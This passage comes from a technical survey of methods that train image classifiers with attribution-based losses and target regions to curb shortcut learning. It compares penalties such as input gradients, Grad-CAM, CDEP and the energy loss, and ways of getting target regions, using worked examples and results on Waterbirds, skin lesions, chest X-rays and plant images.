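with its minimum at $w_1=\lambda/(1+2\lambda)$ and $w_2=1/(1+2\lambda)$. Without a penalty, the model uses only the lake. At $\lambda=1$ both weights are 0.33, and at $\lambda=10$ they are 0.48 for the bird and 0.05 for the lake. The lake's weight reaches zero only in the limit, and the training error rises along the way because the lake was the better predictor.

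A deep network's gradient varies from image to image, so even if a penalty makes it small at the training images, removing the whole lake could still have a large effect on the output.

### One training step

The same procedure works for most attribution losses:

1. Draw a batch of images and labels, with target regions for the images that have them.
2. Run the network and compute the classification loss.
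3. For each image with a region, backpropagate a class score, usually that of the correct class, to the pixels or to a chosen layer. Build the heatmap from the derivatives and keep a record of the calculation.
4. Compare the heatmap with the target region to get the attribution loss.
5. Add the two losses, with weight $\lambda$ on the attribution loss. Backpropagate the total to the network's weights and update them.

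After training, the network runs as usual and needs neither heatmaps nor regions.

Step 5 requires second derivatives because the heatmap already consists of first derivatives. For example, when $wx$ is positive, the tiny network $S=v\,\mathrm{ReLU}(wx)$ has input gradient $vw$. To find how changing $w$ would alter that gradient, training differentiates it with respect to $w$, which gives $v$. In a ReLU network, second derivatives with respect to the inputs are zero wherever they exist, which caused the trouble with ShapleyCAM. But second derivatives taken once with respect to an input and once with respect to a weight are generally not zero, so the penalty can still train the network.

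The extra pass takes time and memory. Rieger and colleagues measured 4.7 seconds for one run through Decoy MNIST with ordinary training and 11.2 seconds with the input-gradient penalty, which also raised peak memory by about 70%. *Batch-CAM* (Ignesti, Moroni and Martinelli, 2025) reduces the overhead by computing Grad-CAM for a whole batch at once instead of image by image.

Some designs avoid second derivatives. A CAM heatmap contains no derivatives, so ordinary backpropagation is enough. *Vision-Language Guided Evidence Alignment for Robust Classification* (Yang, 2026) mostly uses CAM maps this way. Another option is to compute Grad-CAM's channel weights and then treat them as constants. The penalty's gradient then accounts for changes in the activations but not in the channel weights.

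### The weight of the penalty

Researchers usually choose a setting like $\lambda$ by trying several values and keeping the one with the best accuracy on validation images. Ross and colleagues warn that this can fail here, because validation images from the same source as the training images contain the same shortcut. A network that stops using the shortcut loses accuracy on them, so the procedure tends to favour a weak penalty. They recommend increasing $\lambda$ until the two losses are about the same size. In their test, a value ten times too large or too small made little difference, but a far larger one lowered the network's accuracy to the level of guessing, as the loophole of equal probabilities would.

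Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, set a limit on the loss of accuracy instead. They tried values from $10^{-20}$ to $10^{-1}$ and chose the one with the smallest attribution penalty among those that kept test accuracy within 10% of an ordinary network's. On CIFAR-10 photographs, accuracy fell from 93% to 85%. The limit is a judgement about how much accuracy to give up for the preferred heatmap, and using test images to apply it makes the reported results less independent.

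Validation images in which the shortcut fails solve the problem, if they are available. Yang tuned on Waterbirds images in which each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water. But such a set already encodes which cue is the shortcut, and anyone who has one could also use it to choose between networks trained without heatmaps.

Values of the penalty weight $\lambda$ are hard to compare between methods, because the size of the penalty depends on its formula. Ross and colleagues mostly used 1,000, while some Grad-CAM penalties, which can't exceed 1, work with weights of 0.1.

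### Penalising attribution outside the region

An annotator can mark the shortcut, as in Decoy MNIST, or mark the intended evidence and let the loss penalise everything else. Simpson, Dutil and colleagues (2019), in *GradMask*, took the second course with medical scans. Their penalty is the size of the input gradient outside the outline of the lesion:

$$L_{\text{expl}}=\Big\|\frac{\partial S_1}{\partial x}\odot(1-M)\Big\|_2 ,$$

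where $S_1$ is the output for "unhealthy". A variant replaces $S_1$ with $|S_1-S_0|$, the difference from the output for "healthy".

Computing the heatmap from the difference between two class scores, instead of from one score, fixes a serious flaw in the penalty. Suppose a lake raises the waterbird score by 3. The network could make the same predictions if the lake lowered the landbird score by 3 instead. The waterbird heatmap would then no longer show the lake, and a penalty on that heatmap would drop to zero, though the decision would depend on the lake as much as before. The lake changes the difference between the scores by 3 in both cases, so a heatmap of the difference would still show it.

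Simpson and colleagues tested the variant on small training sets of 64 or 128 samples. AUROC rose from 0.809 to 0.836 on liver scans, from 0.776 to 0.783 on pancreatic tumours and from 0.864 to 0.877 on heart scans, but fell from 0.826 to 0.798 on brain tumours. They describe the results as reduced overfitting, although the fall on brain tumours is the largest of the four changes relative to the variation over 20 runs.

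### Penalising the contribution of a group of pixels

Rieger and colleagues replace the gradient with contextual decomposition. For a chosen group of pixels, this method splits the output of each layer into two parts that add up to the whole. One part, $\beta$, comes from the group, and the other comes from everything else. The split begins at the pixels and continues through the layers to the class scores, where $\beta$ measures the importance of the group. Their loss, contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP), is

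$$L=L_{\text{class}}+\lambda\sum_i\sum_G\big\|\beta(x_{i,G})-t_{i,G}\big\|_1 ,$$

where $G$ runs over the chosen groups in image $i$ and $t_{i,G}$ is the importance that the user wants the group to have, such as zero for a shortcut.

CDEP's calculation follows the forward pass, so it needs no second derivatives. On Decoy MNIST it was still slower than the input-gradient penalty (17.1 seconds versus 11.2) and used more memory. It is most efficient when the early layers stay fixed and only the last ones train. Erion and colleagues dispute the claim that CDEP is much faster than their method, and blame errors in the version of their code that Rieger and colleagues used.

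The most realistic test used photographs of skin lesions. About half of the benign images, but none of the malignant ones, contain a coloured patch, like a plaster. Rieger and colleagues found the patches automatically by colour, gave them a target importance of zero, and trained the last layers of a VGG-16. The table shows results on test images without patches. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases that are flagged, and a perfect score is 1.

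| Training | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Ordinary, without the patched images | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.61 |

CDEP performed best, but leaving the patched images out of training achieved more than half of CDEP's gain in F1. The input gradient penalty may have performed poorly because of its training settings. Memory limits forced Rieger and colleagues to use small batches and a low learning rate, and they couldn't search widely for better values. In *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, the same penalty left accuracy on skin lesions almost unchanged.

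Grad-CAM showed less attribution on the patches in the network trained with CDEP. But both this network and the ordinary one had learned to use rulers, which doctors place next to cancerous lesions more often than benign ones. By a rough count, a ruler or similar measure appears in 13% of the cancerous images and 5% of the benign ones. There is no reason to expect a penalty on the patches to affect the use of rulers, but a penalty on everything outside the lesion would cover both.

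Some shortcuts occupy the same pixels as the intended evidence, so a mask cannot separate the two. Rieger and colleagues gave each digit class its own colour in the training images and inverted the colours in the test images. An ordinary network classified 0.2% of the test digits correctly. They then used CDEP to penalise the contributions of single pixels, which carry colour but no shape, and accuracy rose to 31.0%. The input-gradient penalty left accuracy at 0.2%, and the method of Erion and colleagues reached 10.0%, which is no better than guessing. Even with CDEP, the network got most of the digits wrong, though converting the images to greyscale would have made the task easy.

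### Rankings and attribution priors

People can often say which region matters more without being able to say how much. Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, use only the order. They work with models that answer questions about photographs and often rely on the question alone, answering "yellow" whenever someone asks about the colour of bananas. For each region $r$, the model's importance $\alpha_r$ is the sum of the derivatives of the correct answer's score with respect to the region's features. The human importance comes from an experiment in which people sharpened parts of a blurred photograph until they could answer. The loss is

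$$L=\sum_{(r',r)\in\mathcal S}|\alpha_{r'}-\alpha_r|+\lambda L_{\text{task}},$$

where $\mathcal S$ contains the pairs that the model ranks in the opposite order from people. If people rank the bananas above the market stall and the model gives them 0.2 and 0.5, the pair adds 0.3. Once the bananas come first, it adds nothing. Here $\lambda$ multiplies the task loss, and the experiments set it to 10.

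Human data covered about 6% of the training set. On a test designed to have different common answers from the training set, accuracy rose by 7 percentage points to 46.73%. Selvaraju and colleagues also tried training the model's attention weights, which control how much of each region reaches the later layers. The weights then matched people's choices better, but the model relied on the question as much as before, because later layers can make little use of their input. Gradients of the final score at least take those layers into account.

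Erion and colleagues drop the target region and penalise general properties of the attributions. They call such a penalty an attribution prior. For images, they ask neighbouring pixels to have similar attributions:

$$L_{\text{expl}}=\sum_{i,j}|R_{i+1,j}-R_{i,j}|+|R_{i,j+1}-R_{i,j}|.$$

The attributions are expected gradients, the fast approximation to Shapley values described earlier, which averages integrated gradients over many baselines. Computing them accurately at every training step would be far too slow, so each step uses one random baseline and one random point on the line between that baseline and the image. This requires only one extra gradient per step. The estimate for any one image is very noisy, but the noise averages out over many steps.

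On CIFAR-10, the network with smooth attributions was more than twice as accurate as an ordinary one on test images with strong noise, but accuracy on clean images dropped from 93% to 85%. The smoothness prior doesn't target shortcuts, because a heatmap can be smooth whether it covers the gull or the lake. *Shapley Explanation Networks* (2021) penalises Shapley attributions in networks that compute them as part of making a prediction. One penalty concentrates the attributions on a few features. Another keeps any single feature from dominating, which could help when an attacker might tamper with one sensor.

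### Four losses on one heatmap

By 2023, researchers had tried many penalties, mostly on simple datasets and under different conditions. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, compared four of them on two standard collections of photographs, PASCAL VOC 2007 and MS COCO 2014. A heatmap with four cells shows how they differ. Let the positive attributions and the mask be

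$$R=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad M=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The left column contains a bird's head and body, the top right is sky and the bottom right is lake. The energy loss is based on the share of attribution inside the region. Written so that its minimum is zero, it is

$$L_{\text{energy}}=1-\frac{\sum M_{ij}R_{ij}}{\sum R_{ij}}=1-\frac{2+1}{2+1+3}=0.5 .$$

Lowering the lake's attribution from 3 to 2 reduces the loss to 0.4, and raising the head's from 2 to 3 reduces it to 0.43. The loss therefore depends on the bird's attribution relative to the lake's, so training can lower it without reducing the lake's attribution.

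The other losses first divide the map by its largest value. The $L_1$ loss is the average absolute difference between the map and the mask. A generalised form of Ross and colleagues' penalty sums the squared values outside the mask. Per-pixel cross-entropy averages $-\log R_{ij}$ over the cells inside the mask.

| Head, body, lake | Energy | $L_1$ | Squares outside | Cross-entropy inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
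| 2, 1, 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |

In the second row, the lake has no attribution, so the energy loss is already at its minimum. The $L_1$ loss and the cross-entropy still push the body's attribution up to match the head's. This is a drawback when the region is a box, because they also push up attribution on any background inside it. In the last row, the cross-entropy is at its minimum even though the lake has as much attribution as the head.

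Rao and colleagues combined these losses with gradient times input, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM and the built-in explanations of B-cos networks, which break down each prediction by pixel by design. They applied the penalties at the input, several intermediate layers and the last layer. The energy loss gave the best trade-off between F1 and the share of attribution inside the boxes, and the $L_1$ loss gave the best overlap with the boxes. When they enlarged the boxes by up to half, the energy results barely changed, but the $L_1$ results became clearly worse. Training with boxes on only 25 photographs, 1% of the VOC training set, raised the share of attribution inside the boxes by as much as 23 points, with F1 only 0.3 points lower.

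Penalties at the last layer improved the heatmaps of every type of network. Penalties at intermediate layers also improved the heatmaps at the input and made training up to twice as fast. In most cases, though, improving the heatmap's placement reduced accuracy somewhat. The test photographs came from the same source as the training ones, so the surroundings still helped to classify them.

A fairer test is one in which the shortcut fails. Rao and colleagues trained B-cos networks on the version of Waterbirds without exceptions, with boxes on 1% of the images. The worst group is waterbirds on land, and the figures are averages over four runs:

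| Training | Worst group | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.4% | 68.7% |
| Energy loss | 56.1% | 71.2% |
| $L_1$ loss | 51.1% | 69.5% |

The energy loss raised worst-group accuracy by 12.7 points with very little annotation. But random guessing would get half of those birds right, so the network was still unreliable on them. When the task was to name the background instead, penalising attribution inside the boxes raised worst-group accuracy from 56.6% to 62.8%, so the same loss can steer a network towards either the bird or the background.

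Later work has reached much higher accuracy on this dataset. Yang treats the CAM map as a distribution $Q$ over positions and penalises its distance from a target distribution $P$, made by a model trained on images and text:

$$L_{\text{expl}}=\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\log\frac{P_{ij}}{Q_{ij}} .$$

Worst-group accuracy rose from 40.3% to 84.8%. Much of the gain depended on training on classification alone before adding the penalty. When the penalty was active from the start, accuracy reached only 63.4%. This is surprising, because training on classification alone teaches the network the shortcut. Yang suggests that it also gives the network stable features, which the penalty can then redirect. The results don't show that this loss is better than the energy loss, because Yang had target maps for every training image and validation images in which the shortcut failed, and Rao and colleagues had neither.

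### A separate heatmap for each disease

A chest X-ray can show several diseases in different places. If all the boxes formed one mask, the heatmap for a lung nodule could settle on an enlarged heart without any penalty. In October 2026, Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Learning from the Right Regions*, proposed a loss that compares each disease's Grad-CAM map only with that disease's boxes. They rescale the map to run from 0 to 1 and set values below 0.5 to zero. With $G$ for the result and $M^c$ for the boxes of disease $c$, the penalty is the share of the strongest evidence that falls outside the boxes:

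$$\ell_c=1-\frac{\sum_{i,j} G_{ij}\,M^c_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} G_{ij}} .$$

In the four-cell example, the rescaled values are 0.67 for the head, 0.33 for the body and 1 for the lake. The body drops out, so the penalty is 1 − 0.67/1.67 = 0.6. The loss doesn't penalize a heatmap for covering only part of a box, because a rectangle around a lesion also contains healthy tissue. Faruqui and Dubey average the penalties within each disease and then across diseases, so common diseases don't dominate the average.

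They used 15,000 X-rays from VinDr-CXR, a Vietnamese collection with radiologists' boxes for 14 abnormalities, and set aside 1,500 for validation and 1,500 for testing. The networks were EfficientNet-B1, which is a CNN, and three transformers. For the CNN they kept the second derivatives, and for the transformers they treated Grad-CAM's channel weights as constants. The baseline is the same network trained without the penalty, and the guided networks in the table used a penalty weight of 1:

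| Network | Heatmap inside boxes, baseline | Heatmap inside boxes, guided | F1, baseline | F1, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B1 | 0.140 | 0.625 | 0.690 | 0.692 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.052 | 0.551 | 0.617 | 0.654 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.060 | 0.403 | 0.632 | 0.618 |
| Swin-B | 0.095 | 0.570 | 0.683 | 0.699 |

The heatmaps changed substantially, but diagnostic performance hardly did. Even a penalty weight of 0.1 raised the share of the CNN's heatmap inside the boxes to 0.553. Faruqui and Dubey trained each network only once per setting, so the small differences in F1 could be chance. They also used Grad-CAM for both training and evaluation, and they caution that better alignment is not direct evidence of causal faithfulness. The test X-rays came from the same collection as the training X-rays, so a network that kept its shortcuts would not have lost accuracy on them. The penalty also applies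 only to diseases that are present, so it doesn't limit the evidence a network uses to rule a disease out, and 1,060 of the 1,500 test images showed none of the 14 abnormalities.

Five months earlier, Faruqui and Dubey (2026) had trained 224 networks to compare versions of the penalty, one disease at a time, in *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*. As they increased the penalty's weight from 0.25 to 1, the median accuracy stayed about the same, but the average fell slightly and the results varied more. Heatmaps made from the disease score alone were poor. Those made from the difference between the "disease" and "no disease" scores were better, which fits the argument for the contrast variant of GradMask. The October networks have a single output per disease, which already measures the evidence for the disease against the evidence for its absence.

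Faruqui and Dubey also report that the squared difference between scores works best and differences between probabilities work less well. For a correctly classified image, however, the gradients of all these quantities differ only by a positive factor, which rescaling the heatmap cancels. The gaps they report probably come from misclassified images, rounding or chance differences between training runs.

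### Training on the region itself

Region-based augmentation uses the same target regions but no heatmap. It adds altered copies of the images to the training set. In one kind of copy, only the target region remains and the label stays the same, such as a gull on plain grey with the label "waterbird". In the other, the region is missing and the network should be uncertain, such as a lake with the gull painted out and a target of 50% for each class. With $x_M$ for the region alone and $x_{\setminus M}$ for the image without it, the loss is

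$$L=L_{\text{class}}\big(f(x),y\big)+L_{\text{class}}\big(f(x_M),y\big)+\mu\,L_{\text{class}}\big(f(x_{\setminus M}),u\big),$$

where $u$ gives every class the same probability and $\mu$ is a weight. A system can also use only one of the two added terms. Selvaraju and colleagues describe an early relative called Equalizer, for models that write captions. It trains them to be confident about a person's gender when the evidence is visible and unsure when a mask covers the person.

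In the linear model, the two approaches give the same penalty. Removing the bird sets $x_1$ to zero and leaves the score $w_2x_2$. If a score of zero stands for uncertainty, the squared error on this copy is $(w_2x_2)^2$. Since $x_2$ is 1 or −1, this equals $w_2^2$, which is the gradient penalty.

In a deep network, the gradient penalty and augmentation can differ. The earlier function $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x_1-x_2)$ is flat when both inputs are 1, so a penalty on its gradient is already zero. The output is still 1 for a copy of the image without the bird, and training towards uncertainty on that copy would correct this. Augmentation also needs no second derivatives, and it can't inherit the errors of Grad-CAM or any other attribution method.

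Training on altered copies has weaknesses of its own. As in deletion tests, someone has to choose a fill for the missing pixels, and the result may look unnatural. A close-fitting mask also leaves a hole in the shape of a gull. A flexible network could learn to use the bird when the background is plain and the lake when it isn't. It would then do well on the altered copies without changing how it treats ordinary photographs. Ross and colleagues prefer a soft penalty to removing marked features outright because people's marks can be imprecise. If a box cuts off the gull's feet, a copy that shows only the box teaches the network to recognize gulls without them.

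## Where the target region comes from

Attribution losses and region-based augmentation both treat the target region as correct, so the network learns any mistakes in it. The region can come from people, who mark it by hand or correct the network's own heatmaps, or from another model.

### Masks, boxes and points drawn by people

Exact outlines take the most effort to mark. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) points out that marking relevant pixels takes more effort than giving a label, and that people's corrections contain errors, especially those from non-experts. Coarser marks are quicker to make. *Pointly-Supervised Instance Segmentation* (2021) reports that classifying ten points per object as object or background is about five times faster than drawing an outline. Networks trained on these points to outline objects still performed well when the researchers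 flipped 5% of the point labels. Such a network could then supply the target regions.

Only a few images may need marks. Rao and colleagues got large changes in the heatmaps from boxes on 25 photographs, and found that boxes on 10% of the training images worked about as well as boxes on all of them. In the decoy tests of *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, the input-gradient penalty needed only a few dozen marked images, while training on altered copies needed considerably more. Decoys are an easy case, though, because they look much alike in every image. For evidence that varies more between images, *Learning Robust Convolutional Neural Networks with Relevant Feature Focusing via Explanations* (2022) proposes training a second network on people's masks for hundreds of images and using it to mark the rest. Any systematic error in that network then spreads to all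 the images it marks.

The marks can also be incomplete. When they covered only part of each decoy, the input-gradient penalty still raised test accuracy on Decoy MNIST by 19.6 points, compared with 19.9 when they covered all of it. On the clothing images, the penalty's gain fell from 31.1 points to 24.2. The gain from training on altered copies fell much further on clothing, from 29.4 points to 3.4, because part of the decoy was still visible in every copy.

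Boxes, by contrast, include too much. Suppose a lesion fills 20 of the 100 grid cells in a radiologist's box. A heatmap spread evenly over the box has an $L_1$ loss of zero, while one that covers only the lesion is penalized for the other 80 cells. The $L_1$ loss therefore pushes the network toward the less precise map. The energy loss is zero for both maps, so the classification loss determines which one the network learns. Rao and colleagues checked this on photographs that had exact object outlines as well as boxes. Within the boxes, networks trained with the energy loss always placed more of their attribution on the object than networks trained with the $L_1$ loss.

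In their May 2026 study of chest X-rays, Faruqui and Dubey also counted how many boxes the heatmap touched, meaning that it highlighted at least 1% of the box. Ordinary networks did well on this measure only because their heatmaps spread over much of the X-ray. As the penalty's weight rose, a larger share of the attribution fell inside boxes, but the heatmaps touched fewer of them. A network with a concentrated heatmap may be ignoring a second lesion, or it may not need that lesion to make the diagnosis.

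A coarse heatmap will spill over an object's edges even if the object is outlined perfectly. *Distance-Aware eXplanation Based Learning* (Hagos, Belton and colleagues, 2023) therefore penalises attribution to a marked shortcut according to its distance from the object's centre. This requires two masks per image, one for the object and one for the shortcut. The penalty is also small for shortcuts close to the object, such as a ruler beside a skin lesion. Accuracy at telling trains from zebras rose from 84.5% to 93.8%, but this is weak evidence about shortcuts. Hagos and colleagues describe the squares they added to the training photographs as having random brightness, and such squares don't predict the label.

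### Correcting the network's heatmaps

Marking images in advance requires knowing what the network might get wrong. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, instead let people react to what the network has learned. They call the procedure explanatory interactive learning:

1. Train the network on the labelled images.
2. Choose an image and show the user the prediction and its explanation.
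3. If the prediction is wrong, the user corrects the label. If it is right but the explanation highlights something irrelevant, the user marks that part.
4. Turn the mark into a mask for a gradient penalty, or into counterexamples, which are copies with the same label and the marked part randomised or replaced.
5. Retrain, and repeat until the network is good enough or the budget runs out.

On clothing images with decoys, a network trained without corrections classified 48% of test images correctly. One counterexample per training image raised this to 82%, and three raised it to 85%, the same accuracy as with the gradient penalty. A program simulated the user in this test, and its corrections were always right and complete.

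The main experiment used 2,410 images of discs cut from the leaves of healthy and fungus-infected sugar beet plants. The images were hyperspectral, meaning they recorded many wavelengths instead of three colours. A CNN told the two groups apart with 99% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two classes), which was suspiciously high for such a difficult task. Grad-CAM showed that for infected samples the network focused on the agar, the nutrient gel under the leaf. The gel did reflect light differently in the two groups.

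A plant biologist decided that the background was always a wrong reason for a prediction, and the researchers applied this one decision to every sample by making a mask of its tissue. They then retrained the network, penalizing gradients at the last convolutional layer that fell outside the tissue. Balanced accuracy fell to 95%, but the heatmaps now stayed on the leaf and often highlighted the disease spots.

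Schramowski and colleagues had no test images without the shortcut, so they replaced the background in the existing ones with a uniform fill:

| Background fill | Ordinary network | Corrected network |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the background | 81% | 87% |
| Average of the whole image | 50% | 82% |

The corrected network did better with both fills, by 6 points with one and 32 with the other. This improvement is better evidence than the network's heatmaps. The researchers had chosen the penalty's weight by looking at the resulting heatmaps, so it is unsurprising that these looked right. With ordinary colour images, no weight they tried between 0.1 and 1,000 made the network ignore the background completely.

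The plant correction took little work because one rule covered every image, whereas skin lesions need a separate correction for each image. In *Fine-tuning of explainable CNNs for skin lesion classification based on dermatologists’ feedback*, Kadir, Nunnari and Sonntag (2023) convert the Grad-CAM map to black and white so that a dermatologist can correct it by switching pixels between the two. They then train the network on both the labels and the overlap between its map and the corrected one.

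Kadir and colleagues simulated the corrections with existing masks of features such as streaks and globules, and no dermatologist took part in the test. The average overlap with these masks rose only from 0.106 to 0.127, where 1 is perfect. Average sensitivity over the three kinds of lesion stayed at 0.70, but overall accuracy fell from 0.74 to 0.64, mostly because the network classified fewer ordinary moles correctly. Their conclusion that the method preserves classification accuracy is therefore true only of the average sensitivity.

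Neither experiment measured how long real experts would take or how often they would be wrong. Corrections also depend on the heatmap that prompts them. A radiologist asked to correct the misleading Grad-CAM maps in Draelos and Carin's chest-scan study would have been fixing a fault the network didn't have.

### A masker trained with the classifier

A general segmentation model can outline objects without any help from an annotator, but it doesn't know which objects matter for the task. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, argue that poor masks of this kind can make a classifier worse. Their system, ALIGN, trains its own mask generator, a small CNN called the masker, together with the classifier. For an image $x$ of class $y$, the masker produces a soft mask $M$ with values from 0 to 1, and its main loss is

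$$\Big(f_y(x\odot M)-f_y\big(x\odot(1-M)\big)-1\Big)^2,$$

where $f_y$ is the classifier's probability for the correct class. The loss is small when the classifier is confident with only the masked region and unconfident with only the rest. Two further terms keep the mask small and smooth.

Training starts with 200 steps for the classifier alone. The masker and the classifier then take turns for 100 steps, with one fixed while the other trains. The classifier's loss includes a term that pulls its Grad-CAM map towards the mask, and another that keeps predictions and heatmaps consistent when two images of the same class are blended.

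Hong and colleagues compared sources of masks on VLCS, a benchmark that combines four photograph collections with five shared classes. The Segment Anything Model (SAM) is a widely used general segmentation model. The table gives accuracy on test images from the same collection as the training images:

| Mask used in training | VOC2007 | LabelMe | Caltech101 | SUN09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.61 | 80.31 | 99.95 | 81.76 |
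| SAM | 85.51 | 77.66 | 99.80 | 79.70 |
| Brightness of each pixel | 86.90 | 78.79 | 99.86 | 80.13 |
| ALIGN's masker | 86.91 | 80.23 | 99.98 | 82.54 |

SAM's masks lowered accuracy on all four collections, which supports the warning about poor masks, although Hong and colleagues write that masks from outside sources were better than none. Brightness doesn't indicate where the object is, yet on VOC2007 it worked as well as the learned masks, so ALIGN's gain there can't be credited to finding the right region.

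When Hong and colleagues trained on one collection and tested on another, ALIGN had the highest accuracy of five methods in 8 of 12 pairings. On Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs from four locations, it did so in only 1 of 12.

ALIGN needs no annotation, but without it the masker has no information about which evidence is intended. Suppose the classifier has learned to recognise waterbirds by the lake, and gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.9 for the lake alone and 0.2 for the gull alone. A mask over the lake has a loss of $(0.9-0.2-1)^2=0.09$, and a mask over the gull has a loss of $(0.2-0.9-1)^2=2.89$. The masker would learn to mark the lake, and the classifier's heatmap would then move towards the lake. The classifier could pick up such a shortcut during the 200 steps of ordinary training at the start.

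Hong and colleagues also prove that a classifier that ignores the background is less affected when the background changes. The proof assumes that the mask correctly separates the object from the background, which ALIGN would have to ensure.

### Class descriptions and vision-language models

In *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) reintroduce human knowledge with little manual effort. An expert writes one short description of each class, and a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, applies it to individual images. Koebler and colleagues describe the handwritten digit 6, for example, as a line that curves down from the top and forms a closed loop at the bottom.

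The method begins with the training images on which the network is most confident, on the assumption that shortcuts are easy to learn and make it confident. It then computes a heatmap for each image with DeepSHAP and keeps the positive attributions $R_i^+$. To divide the heatmap into regions, it fits $J$ overlapping bell curves to the positions $z_i$ of the pixels, with more weight on pixels that have more attribution:

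$$\max_{\pi,\mu,\Sigma}\ \sum_i p_i\log\sum_{j=1}^{J}\pi_j\,\mathcal N(z_i\mid\mu_j,\Sigma_j),\qquad p_i=\frac{R_i^+}{\sum_m R_m^+}.$$

The method assigns each pixel to the curve that fits it best. The vision-language model, acting as a critic, receives the image, the regions and the class description, and explains whether each region covers relevant evidence. A second call to a language model, the judge, turns the explanation into a yes or no. The regions judged irrelevant form the mask for Ross and colleagues' input-gradient penalty, and the network is then trained further with that penalty.

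Koebler and colleagues tested this on 1,000 knee X-rays, in which a hospital tag appeared on 50% of the healthy knees and 2.5% of the arthritic ones. When they chose the images with the most confident predictions, 56% contained a tag, compared with 25% when they chose at random. Over seven training runs, worst-group accuracy rose by an average of 16 percentage points without a loss of overall accuracy. Balancing the groups by discarding images raised worst-group accuracy more, but it considerably reduced overall accuracy and required someone to record which images had a tag.

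The choice of vision-language model mattered. The middle column below shows how many of the regions that the model rejected really contained part of a tag:

| Critic and judge | Correct rejections | Gain in worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 42% | 9 points |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 16 points |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 20 points |

This measure leaves out tags the model missed. Even the weakest model helped, although most of the regions it rejected contained no tag. Either the penalty works despite many errors, or part of the gain doesn't depend on the region.

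Eighteen people with a data science background agreed with the rejections in 88% of cases, so the method seems to apply a written description roughly as a person would. But the critic evaluates only regions taken from the heatmap, so if the attribution method misses a shortcut, no region will isolate it.

### When a region doesn't capture the intended evidence

All these sources assume that the intended evidence and the shortcut are in different parts of the image. But the surroundings are often legitimately useful. A half-hidden object is more likely to be a bicycle if a person is on top of it, and a penalty on attribution outside the object's box discourages the network from using that clue. Whether context counts as a shortcut depends on where people will use the network. Using the rider is sensible if bicycles there usually have riders, but not if the network has to find abandoned bicycles.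 In medicine, context can be part of the definition. Radiologists usually judge whether a heart is enlarged by comparing its width with that of the chest, so a box around the heart leaves out half of the comparison.

A mask also cannot exclude a shortcut inside the object, and the sugar beet experiment may contain an example. The researchers sprayed the plants with spores and kept them in plastic bags for two days, while the healthy leaves came from untreated plants. If the treatment changed the leaves in a way unrelated to the disease, the tissue mask would still let the network use that change. The corrected network could still classify infected leaves that had no visible symptoms. It may have detected either the early disease or the treatment, and a heatmap on the leaf cannot distinguish between the two.

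Some cues affect the whole image, so a mask can't exclude them without excluding the object too. A different camera, for example, can change the colour or sharpness everywhere. The annotator then has to specify a property rather than a region, and it is simpler to vary that property directly, by training on copies with altered colours or added blur, than to express it through a heatmap. In hyperspectral images, Grad-CAM can show which wavelengths mattered as well as which positions, so a biologist could in principle mark some wavelengths as irrelevant.

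Experts may also mark different regions in the same image. *DUE* (2024) lists methods for this, including RES, which handles inaccurate and inconsistent marks, and MAGI, which combines several noisy sets of marks. Combining marks makes sense if the experts have the same feature in mind and only outline it differently. If one dermatologist relies on a lesion's border and another on its colour, the average of their marks matches neither expert's reasoning. Allowing the network to use any area that either expert marked avoids choosing between them, but it includes both experts' mistakes.

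Sometimes nobody knows which evidence the network should use. Koebler and colleagues note that experts may have learned patterns intuitively and find them hard to describe. Schramowski and colleagues say that even an expert can't be sure what a valid explanation looks like for a leaf in the early stages of disease. They recommend penalising only what is clearly wrong, so that the network can still learn to use valid evidence that biologists haven't noticed.

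This freedom also lets the network switch to another shortcut. When *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* penalised the coloured patches in skin photographs, the new heatmaps highlighted the dark corners of the images, which the researchers hadn't thought to mark. They count this as a benefit because it exposed a problem they could fix in the next round. But it only helps if someone looks at the new heatmaps, recognises that the dark corners are irrelevant and has the budget to train again.

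## Whether training on heatmaps changes the evidence a model uses

A biologist who marks a leaf wants the network to rely on the leaf. An attribution loss works towards this indirectly, by changing a heatmap, and the case for it rests on four premises:

1. The heatmap reports the evidence that the network uses.
2. The network can't improve its heatmap without changing that evidence.
3. The target region contains the intended evidence and leaves out the shortcut.
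4. Any gain comes from what the region marks, not from a general effect of adding a penalty.

If all four conditions hold, lowering the attribution loss makes the network use the intended evidence instead of the shortcut. If any of them fails, the heatmap can improve while the network still uses the lake, or accuracy can improve for reasons unrelated to the annotations.

There is already reason to doubt that heatmaps show the evidence a network uses. Grad-CAM highlighted a strip of the image that Taimeskhanov and colleagues' masked network could not use, and its ranking of patches agreed only weakly with the ranking from occlusion. A heatmap with such errors can still help someone find a planted marker. Training needs a more accurate one, because it adjusts millions of weights in whatever direction lowers the penalty, and some of those directions exploit the heatmap's errors.

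### Changing the map and keeping the evidence

In the earlier example, early layers carry a distant marker's signal into the foreground cell, so a Grad-CAM penalty would be zero even though the marker supplied three quarters of the score. Global average pooling ignores position, so a network could move activations between cells without changing its predictions.

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, trained networks to produce misleading heatmaps on purpose. They started from standard ImageNet classifiers and continued training with the loss

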